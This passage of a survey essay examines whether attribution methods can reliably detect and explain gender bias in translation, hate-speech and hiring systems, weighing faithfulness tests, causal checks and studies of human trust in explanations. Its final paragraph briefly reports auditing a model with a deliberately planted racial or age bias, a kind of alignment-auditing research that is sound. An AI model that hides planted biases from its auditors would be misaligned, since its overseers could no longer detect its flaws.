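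Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the input. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods ranked the top words incorrectly. This is an important gap in the evidence for using these methods in audits, because a gender cue is usually one short word.

Removal tests also have a limit that better scores can't overcome. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that a language model can write plausible text from memory after the relevant input is removed. Likewise, if a translation keeps its masculine form after "he" is removed, that doesn't prove the pronoun had no influence.

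Tests like these can still rank methods. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) combined the scores for successive parts of a model's output into a graph. In deletion tests with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on two datasets, the graphs beat the standard approach in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. This shows only that the graphs are better than the standard approach, not that they are accurate. Following influence through earlier output could be useful for gender too, since the Dutch pronoun in "The teacher loses her job" depended on a noun the system had already written.

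The results are weakest for the direction of an effect, which matters most for gender. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. For integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, the scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect. Their correlation with its direction was −0.05 in the simpler of two set-ups and not significant in either. The study tested features inside a model rather than words in a sentence, but it shows that the sign of an attribution score can be wrong.

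## Whether attributions agree with bias tests, and what an auditor can conclude

Most of the translation and speech studies report attribution scores alongside a behavioural bias test, but few check whether the scores predict the behaviour. In the table, "causal check" means changing the input or the model according to the scores and seeing whether the gender in the output changes.

| Study | Attribution | Behavioural test | Do they agree? | Causal check on the scores |
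|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarti and colleagues | Three gradient methods | Probabilities of "he" and "she", compared with employment figures | Mostly not; the probabilities follow employment, but the occupation's he/she scores don't | None for the Turkish sentences; one replaced noun in a Dutch example |
| Costa-jussà and colleagues | Attention multiplied by value vectors | WinoMT accuracy and gaps | With accuracy, but not consistently with the gaps | None |
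| Attanasio and colleagues | Integrated gradients | WinoMT accuracy by gender and occupation | Mostly not; the comparison of correct and wrong translations is unclear | None |
| Manna and colleagues | Attention weights | Minimal pairs and prior bias | Partly; attention rose most at a stage when accuracy did not | None; the pairs test the pronoun, not the attention |
| *What Triggers my Model?* | Contrastive gradients | None; the comparison is with words that people marked | Unknown | None |
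| Conti and colleagues | Contrastive occlusion of sounds | Accuracy by speaker's gender | Partly; "I" scores highest more often in the more accurate system | Hiding the highest-scoring sounds, without a random control |

Only Conti and colleagues ran a causal check across a whole dataset. The other studies rely on correlations or on differences between averages, but later papers sometimes treat their conclusions as settled. For example, *What Triggers my Model?* cites the positive conclusions of Sarti and colleagues and of Attanasio and colleagues as confirmation that interpretability is a suitable way to study gender bias.

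Conti and colleagues cite the same two studies as evidence that wrong translations typically occur because models fail to attend to the gendered pronoun. But the Turkish sentences contain no gendered pronoun, and in the Dutch example "her" had a high score even though the translation was wrong. An auditor who read only the later papers would overestimate the support for this claim.

### Agreement between models, groups and sentences

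The studies also looked for agreement at different levels. Costa-jussà et al., Manna et al. and Conti et al. compared models to see whether the ones that handle gender better also draw more on the relevant words. Attanasio et al. compared groups of sentences within one model, and Sarti et al. compared occupations. Conti et al. also tested the explanation of a single translation by hiding sounds in the recording.

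Attributions and bias tests can agree at one level without agreeing at another. The numbers below are invented. F is again the log probability of the feminine form minus that of the masculine form.

| Model | Pronoun's score in three sentences | Rise in F when "she" replaces "he" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 2, 4, 6 |

Within each model, the scores rank the sentences perfectly. But model A has the higher average score, even though the pronoun affects model B twice as much. Someone who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that model A uses the pronoun more.

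Average scores can also match behaviour when individual scores don't, because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of sentences. This matters when a user complains that a system called her *el mecánico*, since the auditor then has to explain a single translation. Researchers could test how reliable such explanations are by correlating the pronoun's score in each sentence with the effect of swapping that pronoun. None of the studies in the first table did this.

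### The same question in hate-speech detection

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They tested 16 variants of attribution methods on comments that mention people by race, gender or religion. The models were BERT, the similar model RoBERTa, and three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

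Their behavioural test replaces the words for one group with the words for another:

unfairness(x) = | p(label | x) − average p(label | x with another group's words) |

Here x is the comment and "label" is the label the model chose. If a model gives a comment an 80 per cent probability of being toxic when it is about a woman, and 60 per cent when it is about a man, the unfairness is 20 percentage points.

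For each comment, the researchers took the attribution score of the highest-scoring identity word, ignoring its sign, and correlated it with the unfairness. The table shows the results for race in one dataset.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, Euclidean norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean over dimensions | 0.45 | 0.04 |
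| Gradient, Euclidean norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean over dimensions | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input, Euclidean norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input, mean over dimensions | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that attribution can effectively detect biased predictions. The results from the best methods support this for BERT, but for the language model Qwen, the highest correlation is 0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. Attention was among the best methods for BERT and among the weaker ones for Qwen, so an auditor can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

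The scores were more useful for rough screening than the correlations suggest. When the researchers split Qwen's predictions into halves by gradient norm, the average unfairness was 5.02 points in the half with higher norms and 0.09 in the other. Some of this difference may come from the model's confidence, because a nearly certain prediction has a small gradient and also changes little when a word is changed.

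Occlusion succeeds partly because it resembles the unfairness test it is compared with. Occlusion hides an identity word and the test replaces it, so both measure what happens when the original word is gone. An auditor also needs a list of identity words before computing either one, though the list can be incomplete. Detection worked almost as well when the researchers scored only pronouns such as "he" and "she" but measured unfairness with 222 words per gender.

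The unsigned norms did better than the signed means. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the direction of a word's effect is hard to determine, but an auditor of translations needs to know that direction.

General tests of faithfulness did not identify the best methods for finding bias. For BERT, DecompX scored best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Occlusion with absolute values had the highest correlation but one of the worst comprehensiveness scores. Faithfulness tests judge the attribution scores of all the words in a text, whereas a bias audit depends on the scores of a few.

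### Choosing a fairer model, and training one

Attribution was much less useful for comparing models. Wang and colleagues took a standard version and six debiased versions of each BERT-type model, and ran each language model with four prompts. They tested whether the average attribution score of the identity words in one set of comments predicted which version would be fairest on another.

No method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness on the first set. For the language models, that measurement ranked all the versions correctly, and it often takes less computation than attribution. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes the attributions themselves, so scores from different versions are hard to compare. This problem may also affect translation studies that compare attention or attribution between models.

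The scores did help in training. The researchers added a penalty for relying on identity words:

loss = task loss + α × score of the identity words

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty usually made the models fairer on several measures, with little loss of accuracy, but some measures got worse. For race in BERT, using integrated gradients, the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments missed fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points. But the gap in the share of harmless comments wrongly labelled toxic rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version selected to reduce it.

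Methods that don't need attribution can have similar side effects. When the researchers swapped group words in BERT's training data, average unfairness for race fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the gap in missed toxic comments grew from 10.0 to 18.5. An auditor who ran only the swap test would conclude that the repair had worked.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scores could still detect the remaining bias after models were trained against them. Attention became much worse at detecting bias, especially in models trained with an attention penalty, while occlusion and most of the norm-based methods still worked. A score used in training to reduce bias is therefore a poor choice for checking whether bias remains.

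### From hate speech to translation

These results don't carry over directly to translation. In hate-speech detection, a high score for a gendered word is a warning, because a comment's toxicity should not depend on which group it mentions. In translation, a high score may mean that the system is working properly, because the gender it chooses should depend on source words such as "she". The closest match to the hate-speech case is a sentence with no gender cue, such as *O bir teknisyen*, if the auditor scores only the choice between "he" and "she".

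The unfairness formula would also fail to detect a masculine default. A system that used the masculine form for every mechanic would have an unfairness of zero, since swapping "he" and "she" would change nothing. Minimal pair accuracy would correctly score the same system at zero per cent.

Another study of text classifiers, *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023), compared fairness with how plausible people find a model's explanations. It used two datasets with human-marked explanations, one of which included people's gender. The study found that fairness and explainability were "orthogonal", meaning that a model's result on one did little to predict its result on the other. Agreement between attributions and people's judgments, which *What Triggers my Model?* measured for translation, is therefore weak evidence about bias.

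### What attribution can add to an audit

A behavioural test covers only the changes someone thought to make, but attribution can suggest others. The best example in the translation studies is the high score of "I" in speech translation, which Conti and colleagues noticed only when they looked at the attribution maps. In the Dutch example, the scores pointed to *leraar*, a word in the translation itself.

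Attribution can also reduce the number of translations an audit needs. Trying five replacements for every word of a 20-word sentence takes 100 extra translations, but trying them for only the three highest-scoring words takes 15. The shortcut helps only if those words affect the translated gender more often than other words do. The auditor can check this by also replacing three randomly chosen words in each sentence. If 30 of 100 high-scoring words change the gender when replaced, but only 5 of 100 random words do, the scores are useful for that audit, even if they don't measure each word's contribution exactly.

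*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) first tests for bias by changing protected attributes, such as gender, and flagging the hiring decisions that change as a result. It then adds an explanation, which gives human reviewers a shorter list of cases to examine. A correction based on attribution made outcomes more equal between groups, but not fully equal, because seemingly neutral qualifications still carried information about the protected attributes. Context words could have the same effect in translation, so removing the influence of "nurse" might leave that of "caring".

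The evidence for repairs is stronger in hate-speech detection than in translation. Wang and colleagues' penalties improved several hate-speech detection measures across models and datasets. In translation, Attanasio and colleagues used pronoun scores to choose prompt examples, but this had no clear benefit for Flan-T5.

### What attribution can miss

In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) found only a handful of NLP studies that used explanations to investigate social bias. Almost all were about hate speech, and most of the studies from their main search used explanations only to illustrate a few examples. Wang and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mostly qualitative and limited to a few methods, citing this review and a 2024 survey by Deck and colleagues.

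Balkır and colleagues point out that most attribution methods explain one prediction at a time, so the user has to decide which predictions to examine. An attribution map that highlights "scotch" in one sentence about a consumer doesn't show how many other sentences the word would affect.

Some biases do not come from any particular word. Balkır and colleagues give the example of training methods that protect privacy, which reduce accuracy more for under-represented groups than for others. A masculine default in translation is similar, because it is present whatever the words are.

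Even when an attribution map highlights the word responsible, people may not recognise the problem. Balkır and colleagues describe a hate-speech model that wrongly flags comments because they contain slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. A map that highlights the slur would look reasonable to someone who didn't know about this use. Explanations can also be made to look unbiased when the model is biased.

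Most bias measures assess outcomes, while explanations concern the process that led to them. Balkır and colleagues observe that researchers usually judge the fairness of this process by checking whether a model uses words linked to a protected group, such as gendered pronouns. By this standard, the ideal model would ignore such words, but a translation system that ignored "she" would have to rely on a stereotype or a default.

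The link between gender and occupation also exists in society, not just in the training data. Balkır and colleagues argue that researchers therefore have to make a moral decision that a system should not reproduce it. An attribution score may show that "nurse" made a feminine translation more likely, but people have to decide whether that is acceptable when the source does not specify gender.

### How people respond to explanations

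An explanation can mislead an auditor even when everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. They divided 83 people into three groups and gave each group a different amount of accurate but unhelpful information about the model.

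The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two. They also followed it more often when it was wrong (89.3 against 75.3 per cent) and reported more trust than the group with the least information. Of the 28 people in that last group, 12 noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the others, but nobody in any group worked out the full rule.

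The researchers deliberately left out importance scores, which would have revealed that the model used only race and gender. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of irrelevant detail and doesn't show that attribution maps increase trust. Adebayo and colleagues found in an experiment that gradient maps made people less willing to recommend a biased dog classifier. Still, a bias report full of heat maps could have the effect that Correll and colleagues describe if most of the maps were irrelevant to gender.

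*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. Explanations that are easy to read can also mislead. In a small test by Wang and colleagues, annotators looked at attribution maps for 48 comments and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. They found the maps from gradient × input with a norm the easiest to interpret, but their ratings based on those maps had a correlation of only 0.12 with measured unfairness, compared with 0.43 for absolute occlusion scores.

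Explanations that show bias directly can help people make fairer decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to decide on parole. They decided alone, with balanced AI recommendations, and with the same kind of recommendations plus a display of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Their decisions were significantly fairer with the display than when they decided alone, but only marginally fairer than when they saw recommendations without the display.

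A random number generator produced the bias figures in that display, so participants were reacting to warnings that described no real model. The experiment shows that such warnings influence people, but not that people can tell accurate warnings from false ones. An auditor who publishes an attribution map should expect readers to act on it, so it is more important to check the map beforehand.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

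An auditor needs one kind of evidence to claim that a system is biased, another to claim that a certain word affected a translation, and a third to claim that a repair worked.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What attribution can add |
|---|---|---|
| The system is biased | Outputs or probabilities for many sentences, with separate results by gender and occupation | Sentences or words for further tests |
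| A word affected this translation | Replacing the word and comparing the probabilities of the two forms | A shortlist of words to replace |
| A word affects gender in general | The same replacement in many sentences, with other words as a control | Candidate words |
| An attention head or neuron affects the gender | Altering it, with random components as a control | Candidate components |
| A repair worked | The same bias tests before and after, on sentences that did not guide the repair | Examples or a penalty for the repair itself |

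Some audits also locate a disparity more precisely without explaining it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) separates evidence that a model discriminates overall from evidence of where in the input the disparities are greatest. A translation audit could, for example, report that most errors concern women in male-dominated occupations. A developer would then know where to look, but the errors could still come from a stereotype, a default or a failure to link the pronoun.

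A claim that a system "relied on" a word should specify what replaced the word and what changed. In the invented "mechanic … she" sentence, changing "she" to "he" changes F a lot, but the form stays masculine. Changing "mechanic" to a noun with no gender association raises F from −0.5 to +1.5, and the form becomes feminine. An auditor could truthfully report that the system used the pronoun and that it would not have made the error without the stereotype about mechanics.

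Finding information inside a model, as the probes for a speaker's gender did, is weaker evidence than either replacement. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) therefore proposes a tool that would let a reviewer of a hiring system compare two matched résumés. The tool would also record the original concern, the interventions and the alternative explanations so that an independent reviewer could check them. A translation audit could keep the same record for each suspected trigger word, including words that had high scores but made no difference when replaced.

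Balkır and colleagues relate outcome and process to two concepts in anti-discrimination law, respectively disparate impact, where a practice affects groups unequally, and disparate treatment, where it treats people differently because of their group. Comparing a system's accuracy for men and women gives evidence about outcomes, while replacing a word and seeing how the translation changes gives evidence about the process. An untested attribution score is weak evidence about either.

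A test of a repair should also check whether the repair made anything else worse. For translation, that means reporting accuracy for women and men separately, accuracy on the gender of the second person in the sentence, and general translation quality. Attanasio and colleagues took the examples for their prompt from WinoMT and measured the improvement on WinoMT, so their result doesn't show whether the repair would help with ordinary text.

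### Systems that outsiders cannot open

Gradients and attention weights require access to a model's internals, but outsiders can still score words by translating altered versions of a sentence, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did with Microsoft's service. Hiding each word of a 20-word sentence once takes 21 translations, including the original, while a method like LIME may need thousands.

Such scores cannot show that a closed system is unbiased. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that explanations computed from outside a model cannot reliably certify its fairness. An outside auditor must therefore rely mainly on behavioural tests, which can show that a system misgenders women more often than men, or that replacing a word changes the gender used in the translation.

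An outside auditor may see only the final translation, and so can miss a word that changes the probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms without changing which one appears. If the service's translations vary, the auditor can translate the same sentence many times and count each form. With 100 translations, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and halving that margin takes four times as many translations. If the service always returns the same translation, the auditor has to vary the rest of the sentence.

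Behavioural tests are also easy to repeat when a service changes. In September 2025, six months after the first example, Manna and colleagues found that ChatGPT still used the feminine *la governante* for the male housekeeper. An outsider can show that the error persisted without knowing whether the model or the cause had changed.

Asking the system to explain itself is a poor substitute for access to its internals. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes had influenced its own toxicity labels. It answered yes for only 86 of 4,000 labels, and those 86 were less unfair on average than the rest. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged Qwen's labels more accurately, but still did far worse than a simple split by gradient norm. Written explanations can also be persuasive when they are wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible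 explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

Unlike an outsider, a developer can compute contrastive scores, alter attention heads and erase information about gender. But access to a model's internals doesn't always improve an audit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that internal tools helped an automated auditor identify a planted racial bias but made it worse at identifying one based on age. In one of the age cases, the auditor followed a false lead about a drug and never tested the patient's age.
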